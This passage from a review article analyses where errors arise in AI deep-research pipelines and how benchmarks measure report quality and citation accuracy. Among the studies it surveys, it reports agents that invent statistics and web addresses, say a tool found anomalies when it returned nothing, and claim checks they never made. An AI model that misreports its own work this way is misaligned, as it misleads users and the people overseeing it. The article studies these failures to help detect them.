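These shares come from few claims. The researchers averaged over 13 versions of VeriTrail on the books, with about 24 claims from each version, and 15 on the news, with about 32 from each. All the versions used the same six books and seven questions, so they mostly judged the same claims. The published confidence interval of 42 to 53% for the largest share on books is too narrow because it was calculated as if those repeated judgments were separate observations. The human labels show only whether a claim has support, so they can't confirm the stage where an error began.

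### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces both content and citation errors, whereas VeriTrail doesn't consider citations. The 2026 study covers AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source deep research systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In each system, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator produces the report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

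The basic tool is a *local test*, which compares a sentence with everything the agent received. It assumes those inputs are correct. The agent's job is to represent them faithfully and pass on their citations. A judge, GPT-5 mini, first copies out all the input passages that support the sentence. It then looks for four types of error in a fixed order and reports the first one it finds.

| Error type | Meaning | Hospital example |
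|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | The notes give two headcounts, and the report adds that pay caused the fall |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that has no citation | The 2025 headcount comes from a note without a source |
| Uncited output | The inputs have citations, but the sentence has none | "Nurse numbers fell 10%" appears without a citation |
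| Insufficient citations | The sentence leaves out a citation it needs | The sentence about the fall cites only record 1 |

For copied snippets, which can lose essential context, the judge instead decides whether the full page supports the snippet.

To find where an error in the finished report began, Hirsch and colleagues first select sentences that need a citation but lack adequate support from the pages they cite. They then run the local test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator fails, they stop there. If it passes, they test the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and they keep tracing back until an agent fails or they reach an original page.

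One AI-Q report contained a sentence about scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service. The researcher's note contained a made-up procedure, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer sentence and kept the citation. Because that sentence matched the note, the orchestrator passed its local test, and the search traced the error to the researcher.

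Condensing an error in this way can make it harder to notice. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), researchers planted 346 errors and followed them through a four-stage pipeline. Detectors flagged 70.5% of the errors at all four stages. Another 10.7% went undetected from the second stage onwards, and 9.0% from the third. A check of the last stage alone would have missed at least 81 of the 346 errors, including some that were flagged only intermittently.

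### Error rates by role

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and tested up to ten sentences per role for each question. The first six rows of the table show the share of sentences that failed.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
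| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Reporter | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Share of final errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Summarizing one page at a time was much less likely to introduce errors than combining several. Each of AI-Q's search summaries covers all the pages found for a query, while the other two systems summarize each page separately.

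The systems also used different models in different roles, which makes the rates hard to interpret. AI-Q ran its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. This difference may explain why 79% of the researcher's errors were hallucinations, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. MS-Agent also gave its orchestrator the strongest model.

TrajectoryKit used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the errors in every role. Hirsch and colleagues therefore think the type of error depends more on the model's strength than on the system's design. But TrajectoryKit's error rates ranged from 15% to 93% across roles, so an agent's job must also affect how often it makes errors. Separating the effects of model and role would require running the same system with the models swapped between roles.

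The kind of final error also varied between systems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors in the final report concerned citations. Some of its reports cited internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. A program could catch that fault by rejecting any citation that doesn't lead to a source.

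### How poor notes and orchestrator errors fit together

AI-Q's researcher fails on 71% of the sentences in the notes but causes only 15% of the errors that the search traced in finished reports. These percentages have different denominators, and many sentences in the notes never reach the report. Of the 236 errors traced, 200 began with the orchestrator, 35 with the researcher and one with a searcher.

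In AI-Q's reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support, so about 41 in every 100 did not. Splitting those 41 in the same proportions gives roughly 35 that began with the orchestrator and 6 with the researcher. The 35 is close to the orchestrator's separately measured error rate of 30.9%. The search checks the orchestrator first and stops if it finds a mistake there, so it doesn't count any mistake the researcher made on the same claim.

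Even so, six is surprisingly low. The orchestrator handled about 65 sentences correctly, and if it had drawn them at random from the notes, around 46 would have inherited a fault. It may have picked the better material or relied on its other inputs, which include a list of verified sources. Some faults may also have disappeared in the final check, which uses the full pages, whereas the local test compares the researcher's notes with the snippets and summaries the researcher received. A fact that is on the page but not in the snippet counts as a hallucination in the local test and as supported in the final check. The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

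The judge could also attribute errors to the wrong agent by mistake. Four graduate students checked the local test on 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two people labelling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the students, out of six, in 76% of cases and identified the same supporting sentences in 75%. To attribute an error to the researcher correctly, the judge must be right about the orchestrator and then about the researcher. If each verdict is right 76% of the time, independently, both are right only 58% of the time. If the judge wrongly faults the orchestrator, the search ends there, so some of the 200 errors attributed to the orchestrator may belong to other agents.

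The judge's instructions are also lenient. Like those in *DEEPRUBRIC*, they count a sentence as fully supported if the documents support most of it.

### Two fixes for AI-Q

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the original snippets from the pages the researcher cited, instead of the researcher's notes. The second added to the orchestrator's prompt an instruction not to use uncited information.

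| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources, and neither noticeably reduced the report-quality score on DeepResearch Bench. The gain in recall is less certain than it looks, because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. The improvement in precision from using snippets is clearer.

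The instruction mostly worked as intended. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, because other citation faults made up a larger share. The orchestrator's share of all final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose to 23.0%. Some of the researcher's faults may have become visible once the orchestrator stopped making its own mistakes on the same claims, but a fall in the orchestrator's errors would by itself raise the researcher's share.

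### Why the two studies blame different stages

VeriTrail most often traces errors to a middle stage, while the search by Hirsch and colleagues most often traces them to the last agent. Citations seem to explain the difference, since only the second study counts citation errors and the orchestrator writes most of the citations that readers see.

This explains the result for MS-Agent. Hallucinations made up about 11% of its final errors, and almost all of them began with the reporter, one step before the end. It doesn't explain the result for AI-Q, where about 60 of the orchestrator's 200 errors and about 13 of the researcher's 35 were hallucinations. Counting only hallucinations lowers the orchestrator's share of errors from 85% to 82%.

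A better explanation for AI-Q is that its last stage does more than GraphRAG's. GraphRAG writes community reports and partial answers before its final step merges them. AI-Q's orchestrator turns notes from several researchers into a complete report and then edits it. GraphRAG divides these jobs among three stages, which together account for 76% of its errors. The share of errors traced to a stage therefore depends partly on how the designer divides the pipeline.

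The search rules also differ. VeriTrail with q = 3 can continue past a failed check and find support for the claim further back, while the other search always stops at the first failure. This difference probably matters less, because different versions of VeriTrail gave similar distributions of errors.

Although their main findings differ, the studies agree that combining texts is riskier than condensing one. Summaries of single passages caused a fifth of the errors in the book summaries, and the two later stages caused the rest. In AI-Q, single-page snippets were the most reliable text. A designer with limited time should therefore start with the steps that merge many texts, and give those steps the original snippets where possible.

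A third study, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), gives a different answer because it links each error to any earlier error it builds on and counts only the first in each chain. For Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of these first errors occurred in the opening third of the run. Salesforce's system had fewer early ones, and more than 40% of its errors came in the final third. These results are compatible with the other studies, since an early search error can lead to a bad note and then to a bad sentence. When an error occurred also doesn't establish which stage made it, because an orchestrator may act at both the beginning and the end of a run.

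A designer who investigates only wrong answers would miss runs that reach the right answer on unsupported evidence. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such runs, as well as runs that follow an early wrong candidate to the end.

### Faults that belong to the whole run

Yu and colleagues read the logs of two deep research systems on 100 tasks each, looking for three problems that can't be traced from a single bad sentence. In *contradiction neglect*, the system finds conflicting sources but ignores the conflict or relies too heavily on one of them. In *synthesis hallucination*, it fills a gap in the evidence with content the sources don't support. In *goal drifting*, the report moves away from the user's question or instructions.

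| | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Contradiction neglect | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Goal drifting | 51 | 7 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because a run can have several problems. Contradiction neglect rarely occurred alone. In Step Deep Research, 18 of the 23 runs with this problem also had a synthesis hallucination.

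One task was to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable economic effect on its region. For an airport in Rapid City, a search result put direct spending at $295 million, but the report gave $153 million without mentioning the other figure. The report also quoted precise numbers from several sources that the system could not open. A citation check could catch these invented numbers, but it would pass the $153 million if one source supports it. Finding the conflict requires comparing the report with everything the system retrieved.

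GPT-5 judged all the runs, including those whose reports it had written. Models tend to accept their own errors, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images, so the judge may account for part of the gap between the two systems. The systems also differed in model and design.

Badave and colleagues annotated 225 industrial runs from six models answering 42 questions, such as whether a cooling unit's water flow was abnormal in a given week. The table shows how many errors of each type people found, and the last column shows how many of these an LLM judge also found.

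| Type | Meaning | Found by people | Also found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skips a required step or claims to have completed it | 95 | 82% |
| Factual | Contradicts the data | 65 | 77% |
| Scope | Acts outside the agent's assigned role | 49 | 67% |
| Logical | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | 21 | 19% |
| Referential | Refers to an earlier result that doesn't exist | 17 | 18% |

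In one run, the anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the summarising agent answered that it had found anomalies in the water flow. The answer looks normal, so a reader can spot the error only by seeing the tool's empty result in the log. A report pipeline could fail in the same way by writing "no later headcount is available" after a search that crashed.

The errors appeared most often when an agent called a tool (70) or gave a response (58), and less often in its written reasoning (40). They peaked at 63 in the third subtask and fell to nine by the eighth, perhaps partly because few runs had eight subtasks.

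The judge and the human reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a run contained an error (kappa 0.46). The judge flagged 36 runs that the reviewers considered sound and missed 12 that they considered faulty. It was almost useless for detecting logical and referential errors, which requires comparing distant steps. The human labels for these errors may also be unreliable, because only one person reviewed each run.

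### Asking a model to read the whole log

A simpler method would be to give a model the entire log and ask where the run went wrong. Researchers usually define the answer as the *mistake step*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. An agent may act many times in a run, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step.

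Direct questioning works poorly for finding the exact step that caused a failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it identified the right agent in 53% of runs from hand-built systems but the right step in only 19%. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that models were better at naming the agent when they saw the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they read it piece by piece. These benchmarks cover general tasks rather than reports, but their results favour breaking the search into small comparisons, as VeriTrail and the local test do.

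The mistake step is harder to define when agents correct their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and sometimes located the fault later than the original labels did. In most of those cases, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents had repaired it and a different fault caused the failure. The study also found that 26% of the faults were fabrications, including checks that an agent falsely claimed to have made. A log must therefore record what the program did, not just what the agents reported.

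### What a pipeline must log

Tracing is possible only if the pipeline saves the right information during the run. Metropolitansky and Larson had to regenerate many of their book summaries because the original dataset hadn't kept every intermediate output. These studies suggest the following list.

| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every intermediate text, with a unique number | VeriTrail can't follow a claim through a missing text |
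| The texts that went into each call | Without these links, nobody can test an agent against its own inputs |
| The agent, model and prompt for each call | A designer can then tell whether a weak stage needs a new prompt or a stronger model |
| Each source as the system retrieved it, with its address | Web pages change, and the list of addresses exposes invented ones |
| Every change to a shared file, in order | AI-Q's orchestrator reads files that other agents wrote, so the log must show who wrote them last |
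| The source behind each citation marker at every stage | A note number is useful inside the pipeline but useless to the reader |
| Empty results and failed downloads | They reveal claims based on searches that returned nothing |
| The user's instructions, the required steps and each agent's role | Goal drifting, skipped steps and scope errors are otherwise invisible |
| Drafts and verdicts from before each correction | They separate repaired errors from those that reached the report |

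Hirsch and colleagues couldn't test TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they had no copy of the original pages. TrajectoryKit's researchers also wrote notes without citation markers, so the test treated each sentence as citing every page the researcher had found, which makes citation errors harder to detect. All three systems logged their runs differently, so each needed its own program to extract the inputs and outputs.

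A complete log also lets designers test the tracing method on errors of known origin, which neither of the two main studies did. A designer could change 371 to 317 in one saved note, rerun the later stages, and check whether the method traces the error back to that note. Repeating this at every stage would show how often the method identifies the right stage and whether it tends to pick the last one by mistake.

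## Measurements of complete systems

Tracing an error to the stage that caused it requires a log of the run. Companies rarely show how their deep research products search and reason, so outside researchers can usually judge only the finished reports. Some grade a report as a piece of writing and others check its citations. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### How RACE and FACT work

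Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *DeepResearch Bench*. They found 44,019 queries that called for deep research among 96,147 that people had put to a chatbot with web search. Specialists then wrote 100 tasks with the same mix of subjects, half in English and half in Chinese. The developers of WebWeaver and AgentCPM-Report tested their planners on these tasks.

RACE grades the quality of a report in four steps:

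1. A judge model decides how much comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability should count for the task. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
2. The judge writes specific criteria for each of the four qualities and gives each criterion a weight.
3. It reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. A program adds up the weighted scores and calculates

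RACE = 100 × report / (report + reference).

A report that ties with the reference scores 50, and one that gets 8 when the reference gets 7 scores 53.3. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give every report high marks when it scored them without one. The references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and the original judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini Deep Research came first with 48.9, close to the 50 expected when a system is compared with its own earlier work.

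FACT checks citations. A model lists each statement in the report that cites a web address, paired with that address, and removes duplicates. A program fetches each page, and the model checks whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of pairs that pass, and *effective citations* is the average number that pass per report. Citation accuracy is close to citation precision, but FACT has no equivalent of citation recall because it excludes statements without an address. A report with one supported citation and 200 uncited claims could therefore have a citation accuracy of 100%.

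### Good reports with bad citations

Du and colleagues scored 16 systems in 2025. The table shows six of them.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 41 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32 |
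| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 10 |

Across all 16 systems, the correlation between RACE and citation accuracy is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems. RACE can't detect a bad citation because its judge doesn't open the sources, none of the four qualities it scores covers whether the sources support the claims, and a program cleans up the citation formatting before the judge reads the report. An invented but precise figure could raise a report's score for insight.

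RACE also rewards comprehensive reports, and a longer report can contain more mistakes. The figures imply that an average Gemini report had about 137 citations, of which about 25 failed, and that an average Claude 3.7 Sonnet report had about 35, of which two failed.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap. Each system received the abstract of a recent paper and wrote that paper's related-work section, using only papers from one online archive. A judge preferred the organisation of OpenAI's Deep Research to that of the human-written section 86% of the time, and no system did better. But the cited sources fully supported only 14% of Deep Research's sentences. An agent built on Claude Opus 4 reached 76%, and the best version of the researchers' own pipeline, which filters and ranks sources before writing, reached 94%.

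The benchmark can also test how well a pipeline uses sources separately from how well it finds them. When Patel and colleagues gave one version of their pipeline all the important papers that the human authors had cited, its coverage of key facts rose from 31% to 53%, but almost half of the facts were still missing.

Newer systems also rank differently on report quality and factuality. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* compares 13 of them on 50 tasks and checks their statements against evidence from the web. Kimi K2.5 came fourth for report quality (76.0) and twelfth for factuality (64.1), while Manus came last for quality (53.6) and joint fifth for factuality (76.4). ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 did well on both (76.4 and 85.5), so well-written reports don't have to be less accurate. The company behind MiroThinker ran this comparison, and three of the 13 systems are its own.

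### Scores from late 2026

In May 2026 the maintainers of DeepResearch Bench replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge because Google was about to retire it. GPT-5.5 now judges RACE and GPT-5.4 mini judges FACT. The project page lists scores from the old and new judges separately, and results from 2025 can't be compared directly with newer ones.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives RACE scores from September 2026 under the new judge. Meituan's own system, LongCat, scored 55.3, ahead of the deep research products of ChatGPT (55.0), Claude (53.4) and Gemini (50.2). On Meituan's in-house benchmark, ChatGPT scored 76.6, LongCat 76.0, Claude 61.4 and Gemini 42.5, a far wider spread than on RACE.

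The narrow spread on RACE may come partly from the formula. If criteria run from 0 to 10 and the reference averages 8, a perfect report scores 10/(10 + 8), or 55.6%, so all systems clearly better than the reference score between 50% and 55.6%.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) gave several models the same search tools, which makes the models themselves easier to compare. On DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.8, Kimi K3 48.4, GLM-5.3 45.6, Claude Opus 4.8 45.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44.5. These late-2026 scores measure quality. Nobody appears to have published FACT scores for these systems, so it is unclear whether their citations have improved along with their writing.

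**DRBench Pro** (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures what a report leaves out. Despite the name, a different team built this benchmark. They started from a Wikipedia article and followed its links for up to three steps to produce a tree of related topics. A model then wrote a research question about ten branches of the tree and turned every link into a criterion, such as whether the report explains how two people or events are connected. The 144 questions have about 300 criteria each, and the systems receive only the question.

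*Breadth* measures how many branches of the tree a report covers, and *depth* measures how far it follows a chain of related facts. Overall coverage is √(breadth × depth), averaged over the questions. The researchers published results for 16 systems in October 2026. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 (51.0%), o3 Deep Research (49.5%), Qwen3.8 Max (47.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (47.8%).

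Claude Opus 4.8 chose the topics and wrote the questions and criteria, which may have helped Claude Opus 5 in this ranking. When the researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. The criteria also come from Wikipedia, so a system that relies on other good sources may well lose points. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% when it could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia and 36.5% with its own web search, though the two set-ups differed in other ways too. The score counts only what a report covers, so unsupported claims don't lower it.

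*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, takes its tasks from requests that people made to the company's own deep research product. Its criteria cover accuracy, completeness, presentation and citation quality. Perplexity's product came first in every subject. According to the tracker Steel.dev, Anthropic later ran the benchmark with its own Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and reported 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 80.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results are weak evidence of which product is better because each company tested its own, and a single overall score can again hide poor citations.

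### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC checked citations in reports from newer models. A program extracts each sentence and its web addresses from a report, fetches the pages, and records whether each link works. An LLM judge then decides whether each page is on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the sentence.

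| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

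The other six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex, Gemini 3 Flash and three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large). For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a real page on the right subject, which makes the unsupported claims harder to notice. The open models often failed to produce a cited report.

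The gap between relevance and support is probably real, but several features of the design make the exact support figures doubtful.

The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, to assess relevance. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the support check, but its published algorithm passes the same page text to both checks. If the limit applied to both, evidence further down a page would have counted as missing.

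When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but they also write introductions and draw inferences without a source. If a paragraph has three uncited sentences of background and a fourth whose citation fully supports it, the program counts four claims and may mark the first three as unsupported.

The judge compares a sentence with each cited page separately, so a correct sentence that combines figures from two pages produces two failures.

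**Number of queries.** The researchers drew on 130 queries, but probably not every model answered all of them. The success rates include 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%, none of which is possible with 130 runs. All 14 rates fit 30 runs per model (16.7% is 5 out of 30), though they would also fit 60, 90 or 120. If there were 30, Pixtral Large's support rate of 51.4% comes from five reports.

The paper also doesn't name the judge model. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to adjust it, but didn't report how often it agreed with people.

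### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of *tool calls*, such as searches and page visits, that two models could make. The table shows the share of supported claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
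| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of citations that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources is more likely to mix them up.

The average of 42 depends heavily on the two ends of the table. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 fell by 9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 16. The results for two calls may come from very few claims, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. The paper doesn't give the number of claims or queries in this test.

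The scoring method could also cause some of the fall. A model that has read more pages can combine more of them in a sentence, and checking one page at a time penalises those sentences. The model may also write longer passages between citations. Checking each sentence in the reports from 150 calls against all its cited pages together could separate these explanations. If support rose sharply, the models would be citing better than the table suggests. The downward trend in both models is still a reason not to assume that a bigger search budget improves a report's citations.

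### Invented web addresses

A program can check whether a web address exists without judging what the page contains. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies this check to reports that ten systems wrote for DeepResearch Bench. The program requests each address and, if the page is dead, looks it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The address counts as *stale* if the archive has a copy and as invented if it doesn't.

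| System | Addresses | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

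The system with the best RACE score also had the highest share of invented URLs. This may explain many of its failures on FACT, because a nonexistent page can't support a claim.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference seems to reflect Gemini more than deep research, because Gemini supplied 73% of the deep research agents' addresses and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this.

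They call their rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented. The archive's coverage is uneven, so the error could be larger for obscure sources.

GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a second set of questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Between 4% and 9% of the web addresses they cited were dead. The rate was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology, and Claude's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

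**Correcting the addresses.** The researchers turned their check into a small program called urlhealth and let the three models call it while answering 435 questions. It labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and a model can replace a bad address and check again. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

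The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher. The paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as probably invented, although invented addresses should be a subset of the 0.6% that were dead. The status of another 20% was unknown, mostly because websites blocked the program or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of unknown addresses from all three models in a real browser, about 11% didn't work. At that rate, another 2% of GPT-5.1's addresses would be dead.

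The method also requires a model that acts on the program's results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead. The test measured whether addresses worked, not whether the new pages supported the claims. A model that must supply a live link could pick a real page that doesn't support the claim.

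**Newer models.** Researchers have tested the newest models mainly for quality and coverage. *DRBench Pro* includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the newest models in the study by Onweller and colleagues are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For references, *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models Rao and colleagues tested. As the title indicates, more of the model's references could be verified at higher reasoning effort.

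### Why published rates differ

Published rates for unsupported claims range from a few per cent to more than 80%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count.

| Measure | What counts as one item | What the judge reads | Uncited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT (Du and colleagues) | One statement and one address | The live page | Ignored |
| Supported claims (Onweller and colleagues) | One sentence and one address | The live page | Assigned to the next citation |
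| Citation precision (Patel and colleagues) | One citation | The text the system used | Ignored |
| Claim coverage (Patel and colleagues) | One sentence, with its own and its neighbours' citations | The text the system used | Fail unless a neighbour's source supports them |

Suppose a report on the hospital says, "The hospital closed a ward in 2025. The number of nurses fell from 412 in 2024 to 371 in 2025." The second sentence cites two web pages. Each gives one of the headcounts, and neither mentions the ward.

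- The method of Onweller and colleagues produces four pairs, because both citations also apply to the first sentence. No page supports a whole sentence, so a strict judge gives 0%.
- FACT ignores the first sentence. It gives 100% if the model splits the second sentence into two statements, one for each page, and 0% if it doesn't.
- Citation precision in *DeepScholar-Bench* is 100%, because each page supports at least part of its sentence.
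- Claim coverage is 50%, because the two pages together support the second sentence but not the first.

All of these results are for the same two sentences. To compare a pipeline with a published rate, a designer has to use the same counting rules as well as the same questions.

**Live and stored pages.** A live page may have changed or disappeared since the system read it. Studies also differ in how they count pages that don't load. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Rao and colleagues leave out pages that refuse automated visitors, which made up 7 to 17% of the addresses in their second test, depending on the model. They treat links to Reddit as live, because the site blocks bulk checks but the links they tried by hand worked. Counting the Reddit links as dead would raise GPT-5.1's dead-link rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

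Even the models' ranking can depend on such rules. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of dead addresses (9.4%) and Gemini the lowest (4.2%). On the 435 questions in the correction experiment, before any correction, Claude had the lowest share (4.9%) and GPT-5.1 the highest (16.0%). The researchers sampled different answers and classified addresses differently in the two tests, and either difference could have changed the order.

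*CompareDR* (2026) handles missing pages more carefully. Under its instructions, failure to obtain a page isn't a factual error. The instructions also require separate verdicts on the original citation and on whether the claim is true, so a bad citation is still judged bad even if a later search confirms the claim.

Stored text avoids the problem of changing pages, but researchers have it only for systems they run themselves. Patel and colleagues could check machine-written sentences against the exact text the model had used. For the human-written sections, they had only the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, so the automatic scores underestimated how well people cite. They replaced those scores with estimates from a small manual check, which gave a precision of 90% and a coverage of 85%. Compared with those estimates, their best pipeline matched people on citations but missed most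 of the key facts.

A benchmark can also test a system outside the conditions it was built for. OpenScholar, which retrieves scientific literature and revises its own cited answers, scored 1% for citation precision in *DeepScholar-Bench*, but almost all the sources it retrieved there were irrelevant. Patel and colleagues ran it with Llama 4 and limited its search to one archive, so the score probably reflects a poor fit with that search tool more than a general inability to cite.

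*RubricAtlas* (2026) had two judges apply the same ten rules about faults in facts, evidence and reasoning to the same reports. One judge found 11,956 violations and the other found 6,719. Agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.16 across the rules and a maximum of 0.29. For the rule about dropping a source's qualifications, such as "may", one judge flagged 341 questions and the other flagged 25, but both flagged only eight of the same questions. A published rate for this kind of error would therefore depend mostly on which judge was used.

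### Comparisons with expert ratings

To test whether RACE scores match human judgments, Du and colleagues had three experts per task rate reports from four systems on the 50 Chinese tasks. RACE and the experts rated the same report higher in 71% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other in 68%. Agreement with the experts was 59% when the same judge was given a simple prompt asking for a score. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, RACE's agreement with the experts rose to 73%.

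The paper also reports a correlation of 0.995 between the systems' average RACE scores and the experts' average ratings. That figure comes from only four systems, and the simple prompt reached 0.989, so it is less impressive than it looks. The researchers excluded 13 of the 50 tasks from two of their measures because the experts' ratings on them were too inconsistent. The experts rated overall performance and the same four qualities as RACE, so their agreement with it isn't evidence that the citations were good.

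*DRBench Pro* had three experts rate the breadth, depth and overall quality of 72 reports from six systems. The benchmark's scores ranked the reports on each question much as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.70 to 0.75. A simple count of satisfied criteria, without the tree, agreed less well with the experts on overall quality, which supports scoring breadth and depth separately.

Experts also notice problems that these scores miss, as the Wikipedia editors did with STORM's digressions and promotional language. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, 11 doctoral students in computer science judged which references were essential to a related-work section. They chose about half of the references, and the LLM judge labelled only about half of those as essential. The benchmark uses the model's labels to measure whether a system found the key papers, so a system can miss many papers that a specialist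 would expect and lose no points.

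## Cases of published reports with false references

Readers act on reports from consulting firms and governments, and since 2025 several of these organizations have published reports with false references. These cases show which errors reach readers, but they can't be used to evaluate any particular pipeline, because most of the organizations haven't disclosed how they used AI and some deny that it caused the errors.

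Several of the cases came to light through GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations.

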